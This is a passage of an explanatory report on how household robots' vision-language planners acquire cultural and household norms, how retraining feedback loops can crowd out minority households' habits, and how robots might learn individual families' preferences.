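The researchers also couldn't tell whether the disagreements came from people's tastes or from features of their homes that the floor plans don't show. If the user who likes Astro in the open has a bigger living room, a more detailed map would let one model satisfy both users. If their living rooms are identical and only their tastes differ, the model will send the robot to the same spot in both homes, however detailed the map.

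## What norms does a robot have before it sees any home?

Before a robot's planner gets any recordings of housework, its vision-language model has already learned from web pages, including recipes, cleaning tips and arguments about how long cooked rice keeps. The planner therefore probably starts with a default for what to do with leftover rice. Without explicit tuning, language models largely mirror the norms that dominate their training data, according to *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025).

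The web is much less useful for teaching movement. A robot might learn from a recipe site that rice should go in the fridge within an hour, but not how hard to grip the pot. Home data may therefore matter more for how the robot moves than for what it decides to do, although Physical Intelligence's planner also relied on sessions in which experts chose each step.

### Choosing between values

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested the defaults of ten vision-language models that robotics researchers use. Its benchmark has 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 possible actions, about seven per scene. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot can mop the floor or try to comfort her.

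Language models wrote each scene from the profile of a real World Values Survey respondent, a room and a time of day, which added variety. The profiles cover 64 countries. One describes a married 53-year-old professional who works part time in a Libyan city and lives with an in-law. Language models then generated 17 actions per scene, each meant to serve a different value, and predicted how the people present would react. They used those reactions to label the value that each action put first. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint. Automatic checks and about 30 hours of manual review removed nearly half of the original 16,000 scenes.

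Han and colleagues sorted the labels into the ten categories that Li and colleagues used in their US–China survey. These include safety, privacy, efficiency and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing).

In the first test, each model picked the action it judged most appropriate in each scene five times, with the options in a different order each time. The chosen action's category counted as beating the category of every rejected action. Han and colleagues then turned these results into a score for each category, using the formula chatbot developers use to learn from comparisons, and shifted the ten scores to average zero. If safety scored one point more than privacy, the model would choose safety over privacy about 73% of the time.

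Safety and accommodation scored high across the models, while privacy and security (the protection of sensitive information) scored low. A planner with these priorities would probably wait for the two residents at the dinner table to finish talking. It might also open a closed bedroom door to check on someone sooner than some families would like.

The scores can't show whether the models give privacy less weight than residents would, because Han and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same choices. If the choice is between dealing with a wet floor and avoiding a glimpse of somebody's mail, most people might choose safety too. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares language models with people, using written questions, and finds that the models uphold privacy norms more strongly than people do in casual situations. Both results could be right, since a model can rank privacy below safety and still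 be stricter about privacy than most people.

### Telling the planner to choose differently

In the second test, the prompt told the model which value to put first. When that value matched the model's usual choice, the ten models picked a correct action 65% to 80% of the time. When it conflicted, they picked one 13% to 25% of the time, and their average of 19% was about what random picking would have achieved.

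The instruction still probably changed a fair number of the models' choices. A model that always repeated its usual choice would score zero in the conflicting cases, which Han and colleagues defined as those where the usual choice is wrong. Some of the 19% may be variation between runs.

Models may fail because they can't tell which action serves the requested value. Han and colleagues tested this by asking the models to name the value behind each action. Even when a model named the value correctly, it followed the conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in getting models to depart from their defaults.

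Average accuracy in the conflicting cases rose a little, to about 25%, when the prompt named a concrete value, such as "protecting a labeled-allergy-sensitive item", instead of a broad category. A resident correcting such a planner would probably do better to mention the allergy than safety in general, though the planner may still repeat the mistake.

Language models can also follow a prompt too readily. *The Culture Within* (2026) investigates why they abandon a correct answer about a country's norms when the prompt contradicts it. Whether a model follows the prompt may depend on how specific the instruction is. "People here keep leftover rice" more or less gives the answer, whereas "prioritise thrift" leaves the model to work out which action is thrifty.

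The ten models are also small and open, mostly with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, and cost kept them from fully testing Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Larger models may follow instructions better. The benchmark used no physical robot. The models chose from a written list, so the results don't show what a planner would propose unprompted.

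The biggest limitation for household norms is that the language model writing the scenes was instructed not to make a choice difficult only because of invisible preferences or prior agreements. This makes sense for a test based on pictures, but many household norms are invisible preferences or prior agreements. A family's rule that one white bowl is for milk and an identical one is for meat would hardly ever qualify.

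Han and colleagues don't report results by country. Such results would be hard to interpret, because a language model generated the Libyan household and no Libyan judged what the robot did in it.

### Whose judgement counts as correct?

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,077 real video clips of social situations from Ego4D into 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what the camera wearer should do next, and why. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both parts right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

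Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the errors to misjudging norms and less than 25% to perception. Giving GPT-4o five examples from similar situations raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%, which suggests that part of the problem is finding the relevant norm.

But everyone who checked the answers was from the United States, while the Ego4D footage comes from nine countries. A model that judged every scene as Americans do could get full marks. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that norms differ between cultures and that their annotators' backgrounds may have influenced the answers.

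The best comparison of language models with people from many societies is Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling's *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). It uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking or flirting, in each of ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

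All four models made societies look too similar, with an average spread between societies less than half that in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between a model's estimates and the survey was only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The models did better on norms about kissing and flirting than on norms about talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about norms concerning vulgarity. If so, models will probably do worse on housework, because few people write down which end of the shelf their bowls go on.

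Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but none of the models reproduced that difference, whether asked in English or Arabic.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked for ratings without naming a society, which is closest to the situation of a robot that has been told nothing about the family. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But the ratings weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, on which the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. The default is therefore a model's version of American norms, which may not suit American buyers either.

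The survey's participants were mostly students and its scenarios don't cover chores, but its results are still a reason to doubt the variety in Han and colleagues' scenes. If language models understate the differences between societies, the homes they invent for 64 countries are probably more alike than real ones. None of these tests compares a robot planner's decisions about chores with those of people from several societies.

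### Recognising what is in the home

A planner can't follow a norm about an object it doesn't recognise. Most research on this problem uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items labelled with each family's income and country.

In an early study, *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* by DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), six recognition systems were about 10% less accurate on objects from households living on under $50 a month than on those from households with more than $3,500. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. Some objects looked unfamiliar, and others were in unexpected places, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. Microsoft's system labelled a picture of soap from Nepal as food, cheese and bread, a mistake that might lead a robot to put the soap in the fridge.

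*Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) reports larger gaps in CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. In a search of Dollar Street for toilet paper, CLIP found 86.5% of the relevant pictures from the richest quarter of the data and 7.3% of those from the poorest. But the poorer homes' "toilet paper" included grass, leaves and newspaper. Part of the gap therefore comes from the labels, since failing to match a picture of newspaper with "toilet paper" isn't really a mistake.

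The gap persists in newer models. *DINOv3* (2025) compares a large image model with two earlier ones, using the same kind of income groups.

| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 26.9 points |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.5% | 23.1 points |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 21.3 points |

DINOv3 scored 76.7% on pictures from Africa and 90.7% on pictures from Europe. Its main training used pictures without captions, so a shortage of captions in other languages can't fully explain the gap.

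In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) describe a Google image model that developers can build into vision-language models. They took 90% of its picture–text pairs from English web pages and the rest from pages in other languages, partly to improve cultural diversity. Accuracy on Dollar Street still differed by 28 to 33 points between income levels, depending on the version. In eight comparisons with the previous model at the same size and resolution, the gap was only 0.2 to 1.6 points smaller.

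In one test, SigLIP 2's accuracy at identifying the region where a photograph was taken rose from 36.2% to 44.4%. A planner might therefore guess a kitchen's region from its appearance, even if it can't recognise everything in the room. That would help only if the planner had learned the region's norms and acted on them. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) suggests that language models often don't act on such norms.

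Describing objects by their use may help more. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled Dollar Street by function, so that a straw mat filed under "bed" was described as a straw mat used for sleeping. Compared with the original labels, these descriptions narrowed CLIP's performance gap between high- and low-income groups by a median of 6 percentage points.

Nwatu and colleagues also checked whether seven well-known image datasets had categories for the 100 rarest objects in their collection, such as a calabash or an earthen pot. One dataset covered 61, but ImageNet covered eight and COCO only two. Thirty-four of the objects had no category in any of the seven.

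A robot can name an object correctly and still not know the household's norms for using it. Bowls in the collection are used to wash clothes and hands as well as to prepare and serve food. A robot that recognises a bowl could still put the laundry bowl away with the soup bowls.

### Does pre-training or home data win?

Training on the web comes first, but later data can override it. Han and colleagues further trained one of their ten models, a small one, on 70% of their scenes (about 6,000), with prompts that named the value to put first. On scenes it hadn't seen, its accuracy in the conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%, making it much easier to steer. But the test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, and every training example required exactly this skill, whereas recordings of housework contain such decisions only incidentally.

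The answer probably also depends on which decision the robot is making. Home recordings contain many examples of where people put dishes, so they could easily outweigh a default learned from the web. But they contain very little about when to interrupt someone, so a robot's norms for interrupting may come mainly from pre-training, even after its developers collect thousands of hours of home video.

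An experiment could separate the two influences. Researchers would further train one copy of a vision-language model on web pages that recommend keeping leftover rice, and another copy on pages that recommend throwing it away. They would then train each copy separately on two sets of home recordings that differ only in what the demonstrators do with the rice, producing four robots. The food container and the bin should stand side by side, so that both choices need the same skill. The table gives invented results for the share of test runs in which each robot keeps the rice.

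| | Demonstrators keep the rice | Demonstrators throw it away |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages recommend keeping it | 90% | 20% |
| Web pages recommend throwing it away | 80% | 10% |

In this example, changing the recordings shifts the result by 70 percentage points and changing the web pages shifts it by only 10, so the recordings have the larger effect. The researchers should then repeat the test with food that no demonstrator handled, such as soup. If the web pages had the larger effect there, the robots would have learned a habit about rice from the recordings but kept their general default for leftovers. Repeating both tests with recordings from 10, 100 and 1,000 homes would show how much home data it takes to override the web pages.

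A robot company could run a simpler version without building four robots. It could show its planner the same kitchen photographs before and after training on home recordings, ask what to do next, and count how many answers change. This would not test the policy, but it would show which of the planner's defaults survived training.

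## Can the first users' norms crowd out everyone else's?

If a company trains its robot only once, the robot learns whatever habits are in the recordings, but those habits don't become more common in the data. They can become more common once customers' robots start sending recordings back, because the company then repeatedly retrains the model, updates the robots and collects more recordings. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's behaviour changes the data it is next trained on.

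Such a loop could make a household norm rarer in the data in three ways. Households that the robot serves badly may stop using it and so stop supplying recordings. Other households may keep the robot and change their habits to suit it. The company may also record the robot's own actions and train on those.

### When badly served households leave

Suppose again that A households keep their bowls at one end of the shelf and B households at the other, and that the robot generally does things the A way. A round is the time between retrainings. In each round, 80 A households and 20 B households get a robot. By the next round, 90% of the A households still use theirs, but only half of the B households do.

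The number of households of each type in the next round is the current number times the share that stays, plus the new arrivals. This number stops changing when departures equal arrivals. That happens at 800 households for A, when a tenth (80) leave and 80 arrive each round, and at 40 for B, when half (20) leave and 20 arrive.

| Round | A households | B households | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
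| Start | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 152 | 30 | 16.5% |
| 5 | 375 | 39 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 549 | 40 | 6.8% |
| 20 | 712 | 40 | 5.3% |
| Long run | 800 | 40 | 4.8% |

If both types of household stayed at the same rate, high or low, B's share would remain at 20%. The crowding out therefore comes from A households staying at a higher rate, not from their being the majority of buyers.

How much this matters depends on how the robot chooses. A robot that always takes the most common action gets the bowls wrong in every B home when B's share is 20%, so it can't do worse at 5%. But a robot that can use a clue can get worse as B's share falls. In the earlier example of the second dish rack, the robot was right in 90% of B homes, provided they made up more than a tenth of the data. Here they fall below a tenth in round 5, or in round 9 if the company trains on every recording it has ever collected instead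 of only those from current users. Once they fall below a tenth, B households would have even more reason to leave.

The equation comes from *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), which also assumes that a smaller share of users stays when the model makes more errors. In its simulation, a model at first served two equally large groups equally well. Each group gained 1,000 users a round, and users left in proportion to the errors they experienced. Chance differences made one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger group, and the gap grew. In most runs, accuracy for the shrinking group dropped quickly after about 300 rounds.

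They also tested the idea on people, using a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions of it on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English, the minority dialect, and standard American English. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, then said whether they would keep using the program. With ordinary training, about 70% of those typing the minority dialect said they would. With a method that gives extra weight to the examples a model handles worst, about 85% did, with only a small loss for the majority. If new users kept arriving at the same rate, the higher retention would eventually double the number of minority users.

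This is good evidence that poor service affects whether people say they will stay, but weaker evidence about the loop, because Hashimoto and colleagues simulated what happened after the survey. The workers also typed the tweets they were given, which may not have been in their own dialect.

The method appeals to robot makers because nobody has to label which households are type B. But Hashimoto and colleagues warn that it can mistake bad data for a minority. A recording of an operator fumbling with a plate and a recording of an unusual way of stacking plates may both be hard for the model to predict, but the company wants to give extra weight only to the second.

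In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) gave nine households in Switzerland a Roomba each and followed them for six months. Three made it part of their routine, four used it occasionally and two stopped using it. Standards of cleanliness didn't predict which households kept using the robot. Of the two that cleaned almost obsessively, one adopted it and the other rejected it, and the two that hardly cleaned split the same way. The households that gave up had started with the highest expectations, and one of them had door sills that the robot couldn't cross. Nine households are too few to establish whether household norms lead people to give up home robots, and a vacuum cleaner has fewer norms to break than a robot that handles dishes.

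### Does it matter who came first?

In the retention example, the first buyers have no lasting influence. A fleet that began with 1,000 B households and no A households would still end up with 800 A and 40 B. The A households become the majority because the example assumes that the robot will always suit them.

Early adopters can gain a lasting advantage if the robot follows the norms of whichever group is larger. Suppose two groups, A and B, have different norms, and each round the robot keeps 90% of the households in the group it follows and half of those in the other. It has 800 A households and 40 B households when its price falls and a different public starts buying it. Each round now adds 20 A households and 80 B households. The totals move toward 200 A households and 160 B households, so the robot keeps following A's norms even though 80% of new buyers are from B.

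A households fall to 200 and B households rise to 160. A is still the majority, so the robot's default never changes, even though four out of five new buyers follow B. If these new buyers had been the first customers, the robot would have followed B from the start, and the fleet would have settled at 800 B and 40 A. In this example, the early adopters' norm stays the default until fewer than one in six new buyers share it.

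In a simulation in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), even a group that supplied more of the new users could shrink to a small share of users if the system served it worse. Both groups remained when the system kept their average error equal.

Compromises between the groups can be unstable too. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a case where two equal groups want the values −1 and 1, and the model outputs a single number. Zero treats both groups alike, but if users leave quickly enough as errors grow, any small imbalance pulls the model further towards one side, until it serves only one group. In the same way, the robot that averaged its demonstrations and put the bowls partway along the shelf would eventually put them at one end, and which end could depend on chance.

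Word of mouth could widen an early lead. In Sung, Grinter and colleagues' *Housewives or Technophiles?*, 188 of the 379 Roomba owners said they got their first one as a gift, or after seeing it demonstrated or hearing a recommendation. B households that dislike their robot won't recommend it, and friends often keep house in similar ways, so fewer B households would buy one.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) simulates recruitment to a platform with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. The larger a group's share of current users, the more likely the next user is to come from it. In the long run, one of the groups made up 8.9% of users. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) presents the same simulation, so it adds no new evidence.

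### When households adapt to the robot

A household can keep its robot and still stop providing examples of a different norm. Suppose a B family gets tired of finding its bowls at the wrong end of the shelf and starts keeping them where the robot puts them. The next recording from that kitchen shows an A home. If a quarter of the remaining B households gave in each round, their share would fall from 20% to under 5% in five rounds without anyone returning a robot, and the company might even see fewer complaints.

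Of the Roomba owners Sung and colleagues surveyed, 48% had changed their homes for the robot, for example by clearing away wires, moving furniture or tucking in rug tassels. Thirty-eight owners did this before first using it. Owners also vacuumed more often. The number who vacuumed every day rose from 22 to 37, while the number who did so once a month or less fell from 46 to 22.

The designer Jodi Forlizzi, who had already studied Roomba owners with Carl DiSalvo, asked families to keep diaries and take photographs over a year. According to the US National Science Foundation, the Roomba led more men and younger relatives to help with the cleaning. Older women gave up fixed cleaning times and cleaned when they had the chance. Some families decided that having a robot clean under the furniture was worth the effort of keeping the floor clear.

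These changes affect household norms such as who cleans, when, and what may lie on the floor. But people probably adapt less readily than the evidence suggests. Sung and colleagues recruited over 90% of their respondents through San Francisco's Craigslist site, and they acknowledge that they still needed to hear from people who had abandoned their robots. In Switzerland, Fink and colleagues found that relatives helped the robot clean only at the beginning, and that women remained its main users.

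Some of the Swiss households restricted the robot instead of changing their homes. A 71-year-old woman feared it would mark her Persian carpets, so she used it only in the kitchen. Another woman felt it disturbed the mood of the room where she painted. A mother objected to the charging station being near the dining table when friends came to dinner, because it looked "too much like work".

When a family gives up its own way of doing things and accepts the robot's, the recordings it supplies show the robot's way. Keeping the robot out of a room protects the family's norms there, but the family then supplies no recordings of that room. In both cases, the training data lack the family's original way of doing things.

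Adapting to a robot's habits isn't always a loss. Someone who has never cared where the bowls go gives up nothing by moving them, and others may happily rearrange a shelf if it saves them an evening of housework. But recordings can't show whether someone adapted willingly or gave in after months of irritation.

The history of household appliances suggests that when a machine makes something possible, people can come to expect it of one another. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary of historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother*, washing machines and vacuum cleaners at first seemed to offer working-class women middle-class comfort. Over time, the machines mainly replaced work that men, children and servants had done, and middle-class women struggled with "ever higher standards of cleanliness". *Less Work For Mother?*, in Invention & Technology, likewise reports historians'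 surprising conclusion that labour-saving appliances often don't save labour.

The machines changed household norms without learning, so a robot could do the same even if its maker never retrained it. Retraining would also put the new standard into the model and spread it to homes that hadn't adopted it.

### What happens when people follow suggestions?

Software offers better-controlled evidence that people move towards a machine's default. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and a short email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from the language model GPT-4o as they typed.

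The suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. Agarwal and colleagues then compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones to see which group's writing had changed more. The suggestions shifted Indian writing toward the Americans' usual style (by 0.22 standard deviations) more than they shifted American writing toward the Indians' (by 0.12), although both effects were small.

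The topics people chose changed less than the way they wrote about them. Christmas was always the first festival the model suggested, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas hardly changed (three of 24 without suggestions and five of 36 with them). Descriptions of the Indian festival of Diwali lost details of worship and gained general remarks about family gatherings and joy. A program that guessed the writer's country from the emails was right 83% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 60% when they wrote with them. Corrected grammar didn't explain the shift.

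A robot could have a similar effect if it let the family choose the meal but set the table in its own default way. But a writer can ignore a suggestion by typing on, whereas a resident who dislikes where the robot put a bowl has to move it. The extra effort might make people give in more often, or it might annoy them enough to complain. The comparison is also limited because the experiment lasted one session and nobody retrained the model on the essays.

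Studies of recommenders, the programs that suggest films or products, do include the retraining. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes, who chose partly by taste and partly by how high the recommender had ranked each item. When the recommender was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity that would have suited them best. When it was retrained after every step, the choices became more alike than the users' tastes justified, and users gained nothing from the extra similarity. The users who benefited least generally had the most homogenised choices.

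That comparison suggests that repeated training matters more than the original bias. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) compares how men's and women's film profiles change under repeated recommendation. The simulation started with a million real ratings by 6,040 people, and women gave about a quarter of the ratings. Over 20 rounds, three recommenders suggested films, and simulated users added some of them to their profiles. Women's profiles changed more than men's and moved towards the original average, which mostly reflected men's ratings.

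Part of this result follows from how the simulation worked. The simulated users were more likely to accept a film the higher it was ranked, whether or not it resembled films they had liked before, so their choices would naturally drift towards the recommendations. Mansoury and colleagues also point out that the women's profiles changed, not their actual tastes. This would still be a problem for a robot maker, because the company sees only the profile.

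### When the robot's own actions become training data

Robots can also make their default more common in the training data, even if no household leaves or adapts. Suppose a company has 1,000 demonstrations of putting away bowls, 200 of them from B homes. In each round it adds 200 new demonstrations by people, with the same 80/20 split, and 800 recordings of robots working alone. If the robots always use the A end of the shelf, B's share of the data falls to 12% after one round and 9.3% after two, and would eventually approach 4%.

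If the robots instead chose at random in proportion to the data, their recordings would have the same 80/20 split as the demonstrations, and B's share would stay at about 20%. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a general version of this result. Let *m* be the number of new examples from people in each round, *k* the number from the model, and *δ* the most by which a single training run can shift the mixture. The total shift then never exceeds

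*δ* × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

With 200 human and 800 robot recordings per round, the limit is five times *δ*. A training method that distorts the split by at most one percentage point per round could never move it by more than five points, however often the company retrained. With equal numbers of human and robot recordings, the limit would be two points. But a robot that always follows the majority reduces a 20% minority to 0% in one step, so *δ* is at least 20 points and the limit is at least 100, which is too high to protect the minority.

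Taori and Hashimoto tested this on pictures and text. In one experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs. Even when the model had labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. The model's accuracy improved over the same period because it had more data, so a company tracking only average accuracy would have missed the shift.

The results were much worse in another experiment, which used pictures of activities, such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were labelled as women. The first model already labelled 90% of them as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Adding more human labels made little difference because the model exaggerated the skew so much each time it was trained.

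For text, the way the model chose its words mattered. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 for a model that sampled from its learned probabilities, and from 2.5 to 5.7 for one that searched for the most likely passage. The 5.7 average was above the predicted limit.

These results leave a robot's developers with a conflict, because sampling protects the variety in the data but makes the robot unpredictable at home. They could avoid it by letting the robot act consistently and either leaving its own recordings out of training or giving them little weight. This is easier for a robot maker than for a company that collects text from the web, because a robot can mark every recording it makes as its own.

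A company would still be tempted to use the recordings because they cost almost nothing. 1X says it uses data from tasks in the home to improve NEO, and that could include recordings of the robot working alone. A developer might keep only recordings of successful tasks, as Physical Intelligence did with robot recordings in the last stage of π0.5's training. But a bowl placed safely at the wrong end of the shelf would probably count as a success. If the resident moves it the next morning, that shows where the bowl belongs, but it would help only if the company recorded the correction and linked it to the robot's mistake.

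The proof also assumes that the model's outputs don't change the situations it meets later. That is reasonable for a program that labels photographs, but a robot changes the kitchen it works in. Once it has put several bowls at the A end, their positions are no longer good evidence of what the family wants. A robot that had learned to put each bowl beside similar ones would then repeat its own mistake, even before anyone retrained it.

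### How far does the comparison with software hold?

None of these studies measured a feedback loop in the training data of home robots. The Roomba studies recorded how households changed, but didn't test whether those changes affected a later model. The retraining studies used films, pictures and text. In late 2026, it was probably still too early to measure such a loop for NEO.

The clearest difference between robots and software is how often companies can retrain the model. A film website can retrain its recommender every day on millions of choices. If a robot maker retrained its model four times a year, the 300 rounds before the breakdown in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation would take 75 years. But that simulation began with a model that served both groups equally well. In the retention example, where the robot suits one group from the start, B homes fall below a tenth of the data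 in round 5, a little more than a year after the start.

Robot makers also buy much of their data, and a household that returns its robot doesn't change what paid recorders film. If B homes stayed at 20% of the bought recordings, those recordings would need to make up only about a third of all the data to keep B's overall share above a tenth in the long run. Paid recorders already supply a lot of footage, so this is a strong reason to doubt that customers' norms will soon dominate the data. But the bought recordings only help if they show the B way of doing things. A studio where everyone follows one instruction sheet could add thousands of hours without adding any B demonstrations.

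Physical mistakes are easier to notice than slightly dull film recommendations. A family knows at once when a robot breaks a plate, and the company can often see it in the recording too, but a misplaced bowl is obvious only to the family. Visible mistakes could slow the loop by prompting complaints that the company acts on, or speed it up by driving people away sooner. For example, a family that found its milk bowls among the meat plates might stop using the robot before an update fixed the problem.

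The robot's price could also either increase or reduce buyers' influence on the data. Someone who has paid $20,000 for a NEO is less likely to give it up after a bad month than a subscriber who can cancel after the first six months. Subscribers are probably less wealthy than buyers, so cancellations would disproportionately remove less wealthy households' norms from the data. But an owner stuck with an expensive robot has more reason to adapt to it, or may stop using it.

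A company could measure most of this with records it probably keeps, by comparing how many households of different kinds keep using the robot and how often each kind moves things after the robot has put them away. Adaptation would be harder to measure. Researchers would need to photograph cupboards before the robot arrived and a year later. They would also need to do this in similar homes without a robot, because families reorganise their kitchens anyway.

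### Would robot makers buy the missing data?

The best argument against a lasting takeover is that it would cost the companies money. In the retention example, a robot that suited B households as well as it suits A households would have 200 B households as customers in the long run instead of 40. At NEO's subscription price of $499 a month, the extra 160 households would pay about $958,000 a year. Even at $20 an hour, one year of that revenue would pay for nearly 48,000 hours of filming in B homes.

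Companies already have some of these incentives. 1X, for example, can't reach the mass market it wants with a robot that suits only early adopters. Manufacturers have also catered to small religious groups. Several sell ovens with a Sabbath mode, which lets observant Jews keep food warm without operating the controls on the day of rest. A rival could also specialise in households the market leader serves badly, so B households would end up with a different robot instead of none.

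This argument is convincing for groups that are large, easy to identify and able to pay. It is less convincing for a norm that 1% of households follow in every country, if those households share nothing else that a marketing department could recognise. The company would also have to know why people left. A family that says "It didn't suit us" could mean the noise, the price or where the robot put the bowls, and may not say which.

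A company that is still losing money may decide to perfect the robot for its current customers and buy other data later. In the example where the robot follows the larger group, waiting makes the default harder to change, because by then most existing customers are used to it and would be annoyed to lose it.

Households that adapt give the company no such incentive, because they keep paying. Households that decided against buying a robot after seeing what one did in a friend's kitchen don't either, because they don't appear in any record of lost customers.

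## Can a robot learn each household's own norms instead?

If a robot learned a family's norms after delivery, the family wouldn't have to return it or move their own bowls because they disliked its default. Researchers have worked on this kind of personalisation for more than a decade, mostly by studying tidying, where it is easy to check whether each object ended up in the right place. Newman's (2024) doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University describes setting a table and loading a dishwasher as chores that allow almost endless preferences, so a company couldn't program them all in advance.

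### Asking and being told

The simplest method is for residents to tell the robot what they want, but the effort this takes depends heavily on how the robot asks. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared several methods for assistive robots for people with paralysis, using videos of a robot at work. Covering every option by choosing between pairs took 153 comparisons. Participants found it much less demanding to say or type what they wanted in their own words. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed signals for a robot, and each query took an average of 27 seconds. At that rate, 153 comparisons would take more than an hour.

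The robot can also ask residents about their preferences. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model interviews the user within a fixed number of messages, then turns the answers into numbered rules, such as always serving drinks cold. Residents can read and correct such rules, but they can only state the ones they think of. Someone who has always rinsed the plates may not realise that this is a rule until the robot breaks it.

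### Inferring a rule from a few examples

Residents may find it easier to give a few examples of where things go. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to work out the rule behind such examples. The user might type that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. The model summarises this as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then applies the rule to clothes the user never mentioned. An image model matches each object on the floor to one of the rule's categories, and the robot puts it away.

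Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios, each with four to ten examples and two to five places to put things. It chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects. Without the examples, the language model had to rely on common sense and got only 45.6% right. The researchers deliberately included many ways of sorting, so that figure doesn't estimate how often a default would suit a real family. A real robot put away 85% of 240 objects correctly, and its failures came from finding, recognising or handling objects rather than from the rules.

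A few examples usually fit more than one rule. If a family shows the robot a blue bowl for meat and a white one for milk, the robot may learn to sort by colour and put a new white meat dish with the milk dishes. If all the bowls look the same, no rule about appearance can work. The family would have to mark one set, or the robot would have to keep track of what each bowl had held.

### Learning a taste from arranged scenes

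Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, did without stated rules altogether. They asked 75 people, recruited through social media, to arrange objects in a simulator, including a dining table and an office desk. A network then compressed each person's arrangement into a short list of numbers representing that person's taste, and tried to rebuild the arrangement from those numbers. Training minimised

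(error in the objects' positions)² + *β* × (distance of the taste from a standard distribution)

The list is too short to record every position, so the network has to learn habits that explain many positions. On the dining table, it separated left-handed from right-handed people without anyone labelling them.

Eight people whose own arrangements weren't in the network's training data rated the results from 0 to 10. For the dining table, the network's arrangements averaged 9.1 when based on the person's own taste and 2.6 when based on a neutral one. When the network had to place a missing object, such as a fork or a cup, it was off by an average of 2.6 cm, compared with 10.4 cm for a method that used the object's average position in other people's arrangements.

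Across the four scenes, people rated the network's versions slightly higher than their own originals (8.8 against 8.5). Kapelyukh and Johns explain that the network uses other people's arrangements to correct small placement errors. But it can't distinguish an error from a household rule that is absent from its training data. If a family deliberately leaves a gap between two stacks of plates and nobody in the training data did, the network may close the gap. The second term in the formula also pulls unusual tastes towards the centre, though Kapelyukh and Johns gave it little weight for the realistic scenes.

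### Predicting from similar households

Film websites recommend what people with similar tastes liked. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, applied this idea to shelves. They asked 1,284 people online whether they would put pairs of groceries on the same shelf, and coded the answers as 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes. The predicted answer of person *j* about pair *i* is

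*μ* + *b<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>* + **s**<sub>*i*</sub> · **t**<sub>*j*</sub>

Here *μ* is the average answer, *b<sub>i</sub>* is how much more often people put this pair together than other pairs, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is how much this person likes putting things together in general. The last term multiplies three numbers describing the pair by three numbers describing the person's taste. For a new user, the robot keeps the numbers for the pairs and works out only that person's numbers, from a few answers or by looking at the shelves.

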